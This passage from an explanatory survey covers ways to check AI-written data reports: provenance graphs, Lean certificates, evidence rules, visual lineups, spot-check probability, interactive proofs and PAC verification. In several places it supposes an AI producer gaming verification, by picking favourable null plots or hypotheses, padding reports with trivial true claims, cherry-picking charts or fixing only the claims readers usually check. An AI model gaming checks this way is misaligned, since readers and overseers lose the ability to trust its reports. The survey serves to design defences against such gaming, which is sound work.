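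In the sentence about the risk scores, however, the system fills in only the scores. The model itself wrote "Warehouse A has the highest restocking risk score." If the stock levels changed so that C had the highest score, rerunning the code would update the numbers, but the sentence would still name A. A Fluid query for the same phrase would look up the warehouse's name. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their check links a sentence to real values but doesn't prove that the sentence describes them correctly.

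The VeriGraph paper measured how well answers were supported by splitting each one into single claims and having a language model judge whether the system's own evidence supported each claim. VeriGraph's evidence supported 87.6% of its claims, compared with 78.5% for the best ordinary agent on this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The paper's advertised 14-point lead is over Claude Opus 4.5, the ordinary agent with the best answers overall. VeriGraph's answers were about as good as Claude's, with an overall score of 73.7 to Claude's 73.2.

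VeriGraph's 87.6% support score was measured differently from the scores of ordinary agents. For ordinary agents, the judge looked for support in the full transcript of the work. For VeriGraph, it looked in the network's claims, which the model had written itself, so a badly worded claim could count as support for an equally bad answer. Answers can also be well supported without being good. When Jin and colleagues skipped the part of the training that used complete worked examples, support rose to 95%, while the overall score for the answers fell to 37.8.

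An example from VeriGraph shows what this kind of record can miss. The model wrote a report on 138,236 card payments from *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from anonymised data and real analysts' questions at the payments company Adyen. One claim in the report is that fee rates range from 10% to 99%, with a mean of 54.3%. Anyone who follows the link will find that the fee file does contain rates from 10 to 99.

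But VeriGraph's claim misreads these rates as percentages. According to the manual that comes with the data, quoted in *Do LLMs Dream of Discrete Algorithms?* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, the fee is the rate multiplied by the value of the payment and divided by 10,000. A rate of 99 therefore means 0.99%, so the fee on a €100 payment is €0.99, not €99. The claim is wrong by a factor of 100, although its link to the data is intact and a rerun would give the same numbers. Jin and colleagues print it as an example of a traceable claim. A reader with no technical training might catch this error, since no shop would accept card payments at a fee of 54%.

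The report's conclusion about fraud has a subtler flaw, which is that it counts the same disputes twice. It says that three findings "independently" point to risky types of payment, two of them being payments with the transaction code G and payments by credit card. In the report's own figures, payments with other codes had a dispute rate of 0%, and so did payments that were not by credit card. Both findings therefore describe the same disputes. Each is correct, and the model linked each to the conclusion, but together they are much weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

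The limits that Jin and colleagues state include the small scale of their training and their focus on data analysis. They suggest using human feedback to teach the model to build more useful networks. They have not tested whether people find more errors with such a network than with an ordinary report.

### Proofs about a pipeline

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) aims for stronger guarantees over a smaller part of the work. Koomullil, who works at the company Ascendr, accepts that nobody can prove a language model's judgement correct, and proposes using the proof checker Lean to prove that every step applied to that judgement afterwards is correct.

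One type of certificate covers answers based on documents. A language model splits the answer into claims and weights each by importance. Another model scores how strongly each retrieved passage supports or contradicts each claim. A fixed rule then uses these scores to classify each claim as supported, contradicted, contested (strong evidence on both sides) or unknown. The system releases the answer only if the supported claims make up enough of the total weight and the contradicted and contested ones make up little enough. Lean checks that the system applied these rules and did the arithmetic correctly.

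An illustrative medical answer in the paper has five claims with a total weight of 8. The diagnosis, the recommended drug and the dose frequency are supported and have a combined weight of 6, or 75% of the total. The documents contradict another claim, that an allergy check found the drug safe, which has a weight of 1.5, or about 19%. A system that checked only for support might release the answer, but the paper's system can block it or drop claims until the rest satisfy all the rules.

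In the example, it drops the allergy claim and the follow-up schedule, for which there was too little evidence. It also drops the drug, because another rule forbids ordering it without a supported allergy check. It keeps the diagnosis and the dose frequency, so the patient's doctor would read how often to give a drug that the answer no longer recommends. Lean can prove that this is the largest part of the answer, by weight, that the rules permit, but nobody had written a rule that the dose depends on the drug.

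Each certificate also carries a hash of the AI output it refers to. Without access to the language model, an auditor can recompute the hash, run Lean and list every assumption the proof makes. Koomullil estimates that Lean would take less than a second for a realistic case. Lean can't prove five assumptions about the judgement of models or people, including that the support scores and the split into claims are correct. Koomullil wants anyone who uses the certificates to keep test results for each assumption they rely on.

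Koomullil tested the document certificate on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several passages. It caught all the planted contradictions and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers. To catch them all, a simpler method based on text similarity had to wrongly block 26.6% of the other answers. These results come from the fifth version of the test plan, after Koomullil had rewritten some of the hypotheses, so they are less convincing than a success at the first attempt. In a separate test, a certificate for the actions of AI agents stopped 67% of planted unsafe actions, against a target of 95%, because the written rules did not cover the rest.

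Koomullil states that a supported claim may still be false, that the documents may be wrong, and that the model could leave out an important claim when it splits up the answer. None of the tests involved a table or chart, and the paper's two longer case studies use made-up numbers. A summary card for users, with a verdict such as "Certified" or "Abstain", has been specified but not built. A non-programmer could read the verdict but would have to rely on an auditor for everything behind it.

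### Access to the originals in court

Rule 1006 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove what records contain when there are too many to read in court. That party must make the originals or duplicates available for the other parties to examine or copy at a reasonable time and place. The judge can also order the party to bring the records to court.

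The current text, in force since December 2024, makes clear that the summary can itself be evidence, whether or not anyone has introduced the underlying records. The records still have to be admissible, so a party can't use a chart to bring in material the court would otherwise exclude. Charts that only help explain other evidence now fall under Rule 107.

In effect, the rule gives the defender's job in GraphTrials to the opposing party, which has a strong reason to look for mistakes. That party can hire an accountant, pick out the records that matter most and question the witness who prepared the chart. These checks work even if no juror can program.

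The rule guarantees access to the records but does not mention the software that summarised them. If an AI system wrote the summary, the other side may have to redo the calculation from the original records, which could be slow but would test the summary better than rerunning the same code. The rule also relies on an opponent with the time and money to check. Someone who asks a chatbot about eight clinics has no such opponent, and a link to the original file helps only if somebody opens it.

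## Is the pattern in the chart more than chance?

A chart can match the right file and still show a meaningless pattern, because random data rarely look even. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) shows nine bar charts of randomly generated data on how accurately 500 people performed nine tasks. Every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally likely, yet accuracy on one task seems to peak at around 70%, and on another hardly anyone scores between 20% and 30%. With ten bars, each would hold 50 people on average, but counts of 43 or 57 are ordinary. An AI system could write a plausible sentence about each chart even though the patterns arose by chance.

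### Hiding the real chart among decoys

Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, proposed a test modelled on the police lineup, in which a witness tries to pick out the suspect from a row of innocent people. Suppose an AI system plots age against waiting time for 60 patients at clinic H and reports that older patients wait longer. The points drift upwards, but only slightly. A lineup would test the claim like this:

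1. State a null hypothesis, a description of how the data would arise if the pattern were not real. Here it is that age and waiting time are unrelated.
2. Generate 19 datasets that fit the null hypothesis. Shuffling the waiting times among the patients does this, because it keeps every age and every wait but breaks any link between them.
3. Draw each of these datasets in exactly the same style as the real chart. The results are called null plots.
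4. Put the real chart in a random position among the null plots, and remove any titles or labels that could give it away.
5. Ask someone who has never seen the real chart which of the 20 panels differs most from the others.

If age and waiting time are unrelated, the real chart should look like any of the shuffled ones, and the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A correct pick therefore has a p-value of 0.05, where the p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true. More panels would give a smaller p-value but would also tire the viewer.

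The 1 in 20 chance stays the same whatever the viewer looks for. A conventional statistical test measures one feature, such as the slope of a line, and the analyst has to choose that feature before seeing the data. Otherwise the analyst could notice a chance pattern and then pick a test that confirms it. In a lineup, the viewer can respond to a slope, a gap or a clump without naming it in advance, because the same viewer also judges the null plots.

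Picking a null plot instead does not show that there is no pattern. Buja and colleagues made two lineups of daily returns on shares in the bank HSBC, and made the null plots by shuffling the days. They expected readers to struggle to find the real returns for 2005, a calm year. The returns for 1998 to 2005 were easier to find because they included two bursts of large price swings, which shuffling scatters across the whole period.

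### Eleven viewers out of 73

One correct pick is weak evidence, since it happens by luck once in 20 lineups. More viewers make the test stronger. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (Loy, Hofmann and Cook, 2017) tests whether the slopes of the lines in a chart differ by more than chance. The chart has one line for each of 65 London schools, showing how pupils' exam results at 16 depended on their reading scores at 11. The null plots show exam results simulated from a model in which all schools have the same slope.

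Of 73 people recruited online, 11 picked the real chart, while luck alone would lead to three or four. The reported p-value is 0.0171. (The chart's caption and the supplement give the count as 10 of 68.)

A simpler calculation treats each viewer as a separate roll of a 20-sided die. The probability of at least 11 successes in 73 rolls is then

P(X ≥ 11) = Σ C(73, k) × (1/20)^k × (19/20)^(73−k), summed from k = 11 to 73,

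which is about 0.001. This is too small because the 73 people all looked at the same 20 panels. By chance, some panels in any lineup are more eye-catching than others, and many viewers will choose the same ones. In the extreme case where everyone has identical taste, all 73 would pick the same panel. If the null hypothesis were true, that panel would be the real chart one time in 20, so even 73 correct picks would have a p-value of only 0.05.

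Real viewers partly agree, so the right p-value lies between these extremes. Vanderplas, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, calculate it with a Dirichlet distribution, which allows some panels to attract more choices than others. Giving each viewer a new set of null plots would reduce the problem but not remove it, because all the viewers would still see the same real chart.

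The choice of null plots can greatly affect how often viewers pick the real chart. Loy and colleagues built five lineups around each real chart, each with a different set of 19 null plots. For the schools, the share of viewers who picked the real chart ranged from 9% to 21%, and the combined p-value was 0.0022. The results varied far more for a chart that compared data with a theoretical distribution. With one set of null plots, 48 of 75 people picked the real chart, but with another, none of 59 did.

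### When viewers and statistical tests disagree

For many patterns, a conventional test is quicker than a lineup. Li, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, investigated why experts still recommend looking at plots. They used residual plots, which show how far each data point lies from a model's prediction. If a straight-line model fits well, the residuals form a shapeless band around zero. A curve in the band suggests the true relationship is not straight, and a band that widens or narrows suggests the model is more reliable in some places than others.

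The researchers simulated data with one of these two faults, at various strengths, and hid each residual plot among 19 null plots. 443 people made 7,974 judgements of 1,152 lineups. For the main comparison, 11 people judged each lineup. When the fault was a curve, a conventional test detected it in 69% of cases and the viewers in 32%. When the fault was uneven spread, the test detected it in 76% of cases and the viewers in 56%. The viewers found only one fault that the test had missed.

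Li and colleagues prefer the viewers' verdicts because, they argue, conventional tests are too sensitive and often reject a model for faults too small to affect any conclusion drawn from it. However, the faults in the simulated data were real, so the tests correctly detected them. Li and colleagues also didn't measure whether the faults that viewers missed would have mattered, and they say more work is needed on how large a fault can be before it matters.

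The lower sensitivity of viewers makes their judgment stronger evidence for one kind of claim in an AI system's report and weaker evidence for another. If the system reports a pattern and viewers pick out the real chart, the pattern is probably strong enough to see. But if the system reports that its model has no visible problems, viewers may agree simply because they can't see the problems.

Lineups are most useful when no suitable test exists or when the data break the conventional test's assumptions. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which viewers did much better than the conventional test on contaminated data.

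### Differences between viewers, and programs that read plots

Viewers don't need much training. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2014) combined ten online experiments with 2,321 participants. Age, country and education only slightly affected how often people picked the real chart from a lineup, and the lineup's difficulty mattered far more. For example, a young American woman with a graduate degree would find the real chart in an estimated 37.7% of lineups of average difficulty, compared with 33.6% for one with a high school education. With practice, people got faster but not consistently more accurate.

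People also vary in how readily they report a difference. Long and Kay (2024), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle?*, reanalysed an experiment in which 59 people viewed lineups of four panels and could answer that there was no discernible difference. Two of them were about equally good at telling real differences from chance ones on three of the four colour scales, but one was much more willing to pick a panel.

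In a standard lineup, a viewer who always picks a panel does little harm, because they still have only a 1 in 20 chance of finding the real chart by luck. A viewer who often answers "no difference" makes real patterns harder to confirm.

Software could replace some of these viewers. Li, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models*, trained a program on 80,000 simulated residual plots to estimate how far each one departs from what a correct model would produce. The program scores each panel in a lineup separately, and the real chart counts as detected if it scores highest. On the plots from the earlier experiment, the program's verdict matched the human one in 68% of cases for uneven spread and 67% for curves. It matched the conventional tests more often, in 86% and 80% of cases. The program was less sensitive than those tests but more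 sensitive than people, so it can't simply replace human viewers.

The program reads only residual plots drawn in one fixed style. In a pilot study, the researchers gave a model whole lineups, and it performed poorly.

It is unclear how well general-purpose multimodal models, which accept both images and text, would do on lineups. The nearest evidence comes from *Do you "see" what I "see"?* (Evans and Downie, 2026), which tested such models with questions about synthetic scientific figures. The models were less accurate on figures with more panels and more plotted elements, and a standard lineup has 20 panels.

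### Keeping the lineup out of the producer's hands

Wickham and colleagues recommend that neither the person showing the lineup nor the person viewing it should know which panel is real. Analysts can test themselves if a program hides the real panel's position, but only once, because afterwards they may recognise the real chart. Someone who has already seen the chart in an AI system's report may recognise it too, so either a colleague has to view the lineup or the report has to show the lineup before the chart. For residual plots, Li and colleagues recommend showing the lineup first.

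These rules are for analysts testing their own discoveries. If an AI producer supplies the lineup as evidence, further precautions make sense, though they are inferred from the protocol, not stated in it.

A program that the producer doesn't control should choose the position of the real chart and reveal it only after the viewer has answered. The same program should generate and draw the null plots. Otherwise, the producer could try several sets and keep the one that makes the real chart stand out. In the experiment by Loy and colleagues, this might have raised correct picks from none of 59 to 48 of 75. Even a slightly different dot size or axis range could also give the real chart away.

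The producer should not choose the null hypothesis either, because it could choose one that is easy to reject. In one of Buja and colleagues' examples, the real chart shows 244 restaurant tips, and the null plots show random values from a bell curve. The real chart is easy to spot because its distribution is lopsided and the tips cluster at whole and half dollars. If an AI system claimed that diners round their tips, a correct pick would not confirm this, since viewers may have noticed only the lopsided shape. Null plots with the same lopsided shape but no rounding would test the claim better. Asking viewers why they chose a panel also helps.

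The null hypothesis can also depend on a choice of data. Majumder and colleagues tested whether the result of the 2012 US presidential election was consistent with the polls. They simulated 19 results from one website's polling averages, and 12 of 72 viewers picked out the real result (p = 0.0077), which suggests it was not. But their numerical simulations with another website's averages showed no sign of a mismatch. A producer that could choose which averages to use could have reported either conclusion.

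To prevent this, the reader, or someone acting for them, can write down the null hypothesis and the data behind it before anyone draws the chart.

### Real patterns with wrong explanations

Even a properly run lineup doesn't check the data for errors, and an error can produce a striking pattern. If a clerk at clinic H recorded waits in hours instead of days for patients over 70, the points would rise steeply with age, and almost every viewer would pick the real chart.

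A lineup also can't show that a report gives the right cause. Shuffling the waits tests whether age and waiting time are related, but not why they are related.

Comparing a real chart with shuffled versions can be especially misleading when the data were collected over time. Suppose an AI system plots a clinic's average wait for each month and claims that a new booking system made waits rise. Waits usually change gradually, so the real line is fairly smooth, while lines with the months shuffled are jagged. Viewers will easily find the real chart even if waits had been rising for a year before the new system arrived. Their picks confirm that the order of the months matters, but not that the booking system made waits rise.

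### Choosing one chart from many

An AI system can draw hundreds of charts and report only the most striking. Suppose it compares waiting time with 100 patient characteristics, none of them related to it, and shows the chart with the strongest pattern. A viewer then sees the strongest of 100 chance patterns among 19 ordinary null plots. If the patterns are independent, the strongest of all 119 is equally likely to be any one of them. A viewer who always picks the strongest pattern will therefore choose the real chart with probability 100/119, or 84%, instead of the 5% expected if the AI had tested only one characteristic.

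The remedy is to repeat the whole search for every null plot. Majumder and colleagues describe a lineup of soybean data in which researchers had selected the gene whose activity differed most between two genetic types of plant. To make each null plot, they randomly reassigned the experimental conditions and repeated every step of the analysis, including selecting the top gene. In the example with 100 characteristics, each null plot would also show the best of 100 chance patterns, and the probability of a lucky pick would return to 1 in 20.

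With this method, viewers may see a clear pattern in every panel. For example, Buja and colleagues used measurements of 3,571 genes from 72 leukaemia samples, and had software search for the view that best separated three types of the disease. With so many genes to choose from, such a search can find some separation even between random groups. Li and colleagues mention a published study in which researchers read too much into a separation of this kind, although the groups did not differ. If the groups in the null plots are just as distinct, the separation in the real chart is no evidence of a difference.

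Repeating the search requires a complete record of it, including the charts the producer discarded. Producers do not always disclose that record, as the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's experiment showed. A reader without it can instead hold back half of the patients before giving the file to the AI system, then run the lineup on that half, testing only the pattern the system reported. The number of charts the system tried no longer matters, because it chose the pattern without seeing those patients.

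## What can a reader conclude after checking only part of the work?

An AI-written report may contain 40 claims, and a reader may have time to check only five. If all five are true, the report is more likely to be sound. How much more likely depends on how long the report is, how many of its claims are false and how the reader chose the five.

### What a pass is worth

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, treat this as a problem in probability. In their model a report makes n claims, and it is either sound or contains f false or unsupported ones. The checker picks b claims at random, and the report passes if none of those is false. A sound report always passes. A bad one passes only if the checks miss every false claim, which happens with probability

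q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims out of n. Bańka and Chudziak then ask how likely a report is to be sound once it has passed, and call this the predictive value of a pass. If p is the probability that the report was sound before anyone checked it, Bayes' rule gives

predictive value of a pass = p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

If a report has 40 claims, two of them false, a reader who checks five at random has a 76% chance (35/40 × 34/39) of missing both false ones. Among 1,000 reports of this length, half of them sound and half with two false claims each, all 500 sound reports would pass the check, and so would about 381 of the others. Of the 881 that pass, 500 are sound, so five successful checks raise the reader's confidence that a report is sound from 50% to 57%.

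This assumes that the reader recognises every false claim they check. If they notice only half of them, 88% of bad reports pass, and a pass raises confidence only to 53%. (The percentages in this example were calculated for this report from the model.) A fail is far more informative than a pass, because finding one false claim is enough to prove that the report is not free of false claims.

The result also depends on the reader's starting confidence. A reader who starts 90% confident, perhaps because earlier reports from the same system proved accurate, ends at 92% after the same five checks.

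Whether 57% is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose acting on a sound report gains $10,000 and acting on a bad one loses $40,000. On average, acting makes money only if the probability that the report is sound is at least 40,000/(10,000 + 40,000), or 80%. A reader who starts at 50% would have to check 20 of the 40 claims and find no errors to reach 80%.

### How true claims hide false ones

Bańka and Chudziak ran their model on FEVEROUS and FEVER, two collections of claims with labels that show whether the evidence supports them. They assembled artificial reports of 10 to 80 claims, with 1,000 sound and 1,000 bad ones for each setting, and simulated 20 spot checks of each report. These are the FEVEROUS results for bad reports with two false claims, five checks and even prior odds:

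| Claims in the report | Bad reports that pass | All reports that pass | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 61% | 82% |
| 80 | 88% | 94% | 53% |

The pass rate would climb from 61% to 94% only because the reports had become longer, but a manager who watched nothing else might conclude that they were getting better. A producer could deliberately raise the rate by adding true but trivial claims, such as "the file has eight rows". It can also rise unintentionally, since AI systems tend to write at length. A reader can partly correct for this by excluding trivial claims from both the count and the sample.

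Checking more claims helps, but the number needed grows with the report. If two claims are false, the chance of missing both is roughly the square of the share left unchecked. If a reader starts out thinking a report is equally likely to contain no false claims or two, becoming 80% confident that it contains none requires cutting that chance to a quarter. The reader would have to check about half the claims and find no errors, which means checking 5 of 10 claims, or 40 of 80. Reaching 90% confidence requires checking 7 of 10 claims, or 53 of 80.

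The dilution depends on errors staying rare as reports get longer. When a fifth of the claims were false at every length, the predictive value of a pass fell only from 82% to 76% as reports grew from 10 to 80 claims. The hardest report to judge is therefore a long one that is almost entirely right. Better AI systems will presumably produce more reports like that, but also more sound ones, which raises the starting probability that a report is sound.

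The close match between these experiments and the formula confirms the arithmetic, but the experiments did not test real reports or real readers. The simulated checker read the labels, so the wording of the claims made no difference. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge this, and add that real claims differ in importance and that real errors may be correlated.

Spot checks can work better when errors are correlated. If an AI system silently drops clinic H from the data, that one mistake might make ten of its 40 claims wrong. Five random checks would miss all ten only 22% of the time. If the reader initially thought the clinic was equally likely to have been kept or dropped, five passes would raise the probability that it was kept to 82% (own calculation). This works only if the reader checks against the original file, because all ten wrong claims would match the system's shortened copy.

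### Which claims to check

The model assumes that the reader picks claims at random. If a producer knows that readers look up the first five numbers, it can make sure those are right. Random choice prevents this, but checking individual claims can still miss errors in how they fit together. In the mathematics-test example from Qian and Ge, both scores matched the logs and only the comparison between them was wrong, so checking either score would not have revealed the error.

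Qian and Ge propose recording which claims depend on which others, so that a reviewer can follow the links and do the easiest checks first. A reader who has to act on one conclusion can use this record to check every claim it rests on. If there are four such claims, four checks cover them, however long the rest of the report is. A reader with time for a fifth check can pick a claim at random. But the producer usually writes the list of dependencies and may leave one out, and Qian and Ge warn that evidence links can be wrong. They set out a research agenda and have not yet measured how well people do with such a record.

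### Comparing two lists with one random number

Spot checks miss rare errors because they test claims one at a time, and every true claim passes. Interactive proofs avoid this problem by having the checker make random choices that the producer cannot predict, and combine the data so that almost any lie leads to a wrong answer somewhere the checker will look.

Suppose an AI system sorts a million waiting times so that a reader can see the longest at the top. The reader needs to know that the sorted list contains exactly the original values. Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders (2017), in *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations*, describe a check that they credit to the computer scientist R. J. Lipton. The reader picks a random number r, subtracts each value x in the original list from r, and multiplies the differences (r − x) together. The reader then does the same with the sorted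 list, using the same r, and compares the two products.

Suppose the original list is 3, 5, 8 and the system returns 3, 6, 7. Both lists have three entries and a sum of 16, so neither counting nor adding reveals the change. But with r = 10, multiplying the differences between r and each entry gives 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 for the original list and 7 × 4 × 3 = 84 for the returned one.

With a million values, the product would have millions of digits, so the checking program divides by a large prime after every multiplication and keeps only the remainder. A convenient prime is 2⁶¹ − 1, about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The values must be whole numbers smaller than the prime, which works for waits in days or payments in cents.

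If the lists contain the same values, the products always agree, since the order of multiplication does not matter. If the values differ, subtracting one product from the other gives a polynomial in r (a sum of powers of r with fixed coefficients) of degree at most n, where n is the number of values. This polynomial is zero for at most n choices of r. With a million values, a false list would pass for at most a million of the 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possible choices, so the chance of error is at most about 4 in 10¹³.

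This holds only if the producer has no access to r before it delivers the list. A producer that had access to r = 10 could return 0, 3, 9, because 10 × 7 × 1 is also 70. The checker should therefore choose r after receiving the list, or keep it secret until then.

A second pass confirms that no value is larger than the one before it. Together the two tests show that the list is a sorted version of the original, so its top entry is the longest wait. Unlike the certificate that gives every entry's original position, this check needs no extra evidence from the producer, and the program needs to store only a few numbers. But the check compares only the values it receives, so a column of waits would still pass if the system had swapped two patients' waits.

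The method is still in use. *Atlas* (2026) makes a search engine's results verifiable by using this comparison and a variant that shows that every value in one list also occurs in another.

Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders, who wanted to catch silent faults in large data-processing systems, give similar checks for other operations. An average is easy to check if the producer also reports how many values went into it, because multiplying the two gives the sum. But the counts need their own check, because a producer could double every average and halve every count in the table of film budgets without changing any total.

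To check a median, the reader counts the values below and above it, and the two counts must match. Four of the new waits at the eight clinics are below 26.5 days and four are above. With an even number of values, this count is not enough, since 27 days would also pass. The reader also has to take the mean of the two middle values, 25 and 28.

### Questions about data the checker no longer holds

The list comparison requires both lists, but a hospital that uploads its records to an AI service may not keep a searchable copy. Cormode, Thaler and Yi (2011), in *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, designed checks for a data owner who sees each record once, on its way to the service, and stores only a few numbers.

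Here is their method for looking up a value, with four of the new clinic waits: 30 for A, 30 for B, 28 for C and 25 for D. Before uploading, the hospital picks two secret random numbers, say 5 and 7. (Real ones would be enormous, and the arithmetic would again use remainders.)

1. During the upload, the hospital combines the waits in pairs using the first secret. A and B give 30 + 30 × 5 = 180, and C and D give 28 + 25 × 5 = 153.
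2. It combines the two results using the second secret, which gives 180 + 153 × 7 = 1,251. It keeps 5, 7 and 1,251 and forgets the waits.
3. Months later it asks the service for clinic C's wait. The service answers 28 and also has to state the wait of C's neighbour, D, which is 25.
4. The hospital now reveals the first secret, 5. The service replies with the combined value for A and B, 180.
5. The hospital recomputes 28 + 25 × 5 = 153 and 180 + 153 × 7 = 1,251. The result matches the number it kept, so it accepts the answer.

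If the service had falsely claimed a wait of 20 days for C, it could have hidden this by adjusting D's wait to fit the first secret, or the value for A and B to fit the second. But it had to state D's wait before it knew the first secret, and it never learned the second. If the secrets are large, the service is extremely unlikely to guess either one.

With a million records, this takes about 20 rounds instead of one, because each round halves the number of combined values. Cormode and colleagues extend the approach to harder questions, such as the total for a range of records that the owner chooses afterwards. In their experiments, one processor core handled about 21 million updates per second during the upload, and checking a proof took less than a millisecond. The chance of accepting a false answer was about 1 in 10¹⁶. When they altered the proofs or the data, the checker rejected the result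 every time.

Each set of secrets works for only one round of questioning, because the round reveals most of them to the service. An owner who expects ten rounds can prepare ten sets. The method guarantees only that an answer agrees with the data as uploaded, so it would not catch a typing error at clinic H.

### Is the reported rule close to the best one?

Often the claim concerns people who are not in any dataset. An AI system might report a rule that predicts which patients respond to a drug, and add that no rule of the same kind would do much better. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to check such claims, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. The checker has a small random sample from the population and does not have to trust the producer, which has a much larger sample or a better kind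 of access.

The error of a rule is the probability that it is wrong about a randomly chosen case. The checker should accept a rule if

error of the reported rule ≤ error of the best rule in the family + ε,

where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. An honest producer with a good rule must be able to pass with high probability, and no producer may get a worse rule accepted except with small probability.

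The left-hand side is easy to estimate. If the rule is wrong about 15% of the time, testing it on about 550 random patients will estimate that error rate to within 3 percentage points. The right-hand side is harder. Whether an error of 15% is excellent or poor depends on how well the best rule in the family does, and finding that out seems to require searching the whole family.

For simple families of rules, such as "patients above a certain age respond", the producer can supply a short proof that no other rule in the family is much better than the reported one. Suppose 20% of patients are under 50 and responded, while another 20% are over 50 and did not (invented figures). A rule with a cut-off of 50 or higher is wrong about the whole first group, and a rule with a lower cut-off is wrong about the whole second group. Every such rule errs on at least 20% of patients, so a reported rule with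 an error of 21% is within one percentage point of the best. Goldwasser and colleagues call this evidence a certificate of loss. To check it, a person only has to count the two groups in a random sample, and about 700 patients would be enough to estimate each group's share to within 3 percentage points.

The reduction in the number of patients needed grows with the complexity of the family of rules. If each of d clinics has its own age cut-off, the number of patients needed to find good cut-offs grows in proportion to d, while the number needed to check them with the producer's help grows roughly with √d. For 400 clinics, these terms are 400 and 20, both multiplied by factors that depend on the tolerance and can be large. This first version also had a weaker guarantee, since the accepted rule could have up to twice the error of the best one, plus ε.

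Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, remove the factor of two and cover a broader family, in which a rule can pick out up to d separate age ranges. They also prove that for every family, in any protocol of this kind, the checker needs a number of cases that grows at least with √d, where d is now the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of its complexity. This limit can be beaten only if the checker knows more about the population. For example, if it knows that a perfect rule exists, it can test the reported rule on a modest sample, however complex the family is.

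Checking a proposed rule, even with help, can take about as many cases as finding a good one from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a family of rules for which this is true, provided the accepted rule has to belong to the family.

Another of their protocols is for cases where the producer can run experiments but the checker sees only random cases. The checker asks the producer for the outcomes of many chosen cases, including some it already knows, and the producer can't tell which those are. A person can borrow the idea by hiding 10 cases with known outcomes among 100 questions. A producer that invents the answers to 30 randomly chosen questions will avoid all 10 known cases only about 2% of the time, but one that invents a single answer will avoid them 90% of the time. The full protocol uses more mathematics to catch lies that would affect the result.

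As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, a proof that the producer ran the promised program could not replace these checks, because even a correct run on good data can produce a poor rule.

### Checking every claim on a small sample

Most everyday analyses are not guaranteed to find the best rule, so Mutreja and Shafer extend PAC verification to statistical algorithms generally. The checker confirms that a result is about as good as a named algorithm would achieve on average. In one of their examples, an agent picks n of 2n items and loses whenever a randomly drawn item is not among them, like a shop that can stock only half of the products its customers ask for. The sample the agent needs grows with n if it works alone, but only with √n if it gets advice from an untrusted producer, apart from factors for the tolerance.

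A checker can save more on a long series of questions about the same population, such as "What share of patients over 70 wait more than a month?" An AI system that explores data usually chooses each question based on earlier answers, so it is likely to find patterns that are due to chance. The best known methods for answering k such questions reliably need a sample that grows with √k. Once the exploration is over, the questions are fixed, so a checker with fresh data needs a sample that grows only with the logarithm of k.

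About 740 randomly chosen patients are enough to estimate one percentage to within 5 points with 95% confidence (own calculations, using Hoeffding's inequality). Estimating 1,000 percentages that accurately, all at once, takes about 2,120 patients, and estimating a million takes about 3,500. A checking program can then reject every claim that differs from the sample by more than 5 points. With 95% confidence, it will accept every true claim and reject every claim that is wrong by more than 10 points.

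The program checks every claim against a small sample of the data, whereas a spot check tests a few claims against all of it, so no false claim goes unchecked. The small sample makes the check less precise, and a claim that is wrong by 3 points will usually pass. A claim about a small group needs a larger sample, because only patients in that group count towards it. The producer must settle its claims before it sees the sample.

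*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) turns this kind of check into a document that anyone can use. The producer publishes its result together with the answers to every query its algorithm made. Each reader can then test those answers on a small sample from their own population without contacting the producer, so a hospital in one country could check an analysis from another. If the test passes, the result is very likely valid for that reader's population, even if the producer's data came from elsewhere. If it fails, the analysis may still have been right for the original population.

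The certificate reduces the data the checker needs but not the computing time, because the checker has to retrace the algorithm's steps to see which queries it would have made. Ngo and Kim also show that no general shortcut exists for a large class of such protocols. They find that a reader can run the check under differential privacy, which protects the individuals in the sample, with little extra data.

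### Claims about a whole distribution

Some claims describe how often every possible value occurs. A reader can easily estimate averages and variances from a random sample, so the producer's help saves little work. *Your Data is Blue, But Can You Prove it?*, a set of slides on proofs about distributions, gives an example where that help matters.

Suppose a shop says that exactly half of its million loyalty-card numbers are in use, and that all of those are used equally often. The checker can draw random purchases and see their card numbers. It runs two tests:

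1. It draws some purchases and counts the pairs with the same card number. If the claim is true, any two purchases match with a probability of 2 in a million.
2. It mixes real card numbers from a few purchases with decoys, which are random numbers between one and a million. It shuffles them and asks the shop to mark each number as used or unused. The shop must mark all the real ones as used, and about half of the decoys.

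If more than half of the numbers were in use, the shop would have trouble with the second test, because more than half of the decoys would also be in use and the shop could not tell those from the real ones. To keep the share of marked decoys down to half, it would have to mark some used numbers as unused, and at least one of those would probably be real. If half of the numbers or fewer were in use but unevenly, the first test would produce too many matches.

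For N possible values, the checker needs a sample that grows with √N, compared with N^(2/3) for a checker working alone. With a million card numbers, that means 1,000 purchases instead of 10,000, before constant factors. The constants matter because 1,000 purchases would contain only one matching pair on average, and a usable count takes several thousand purchases.

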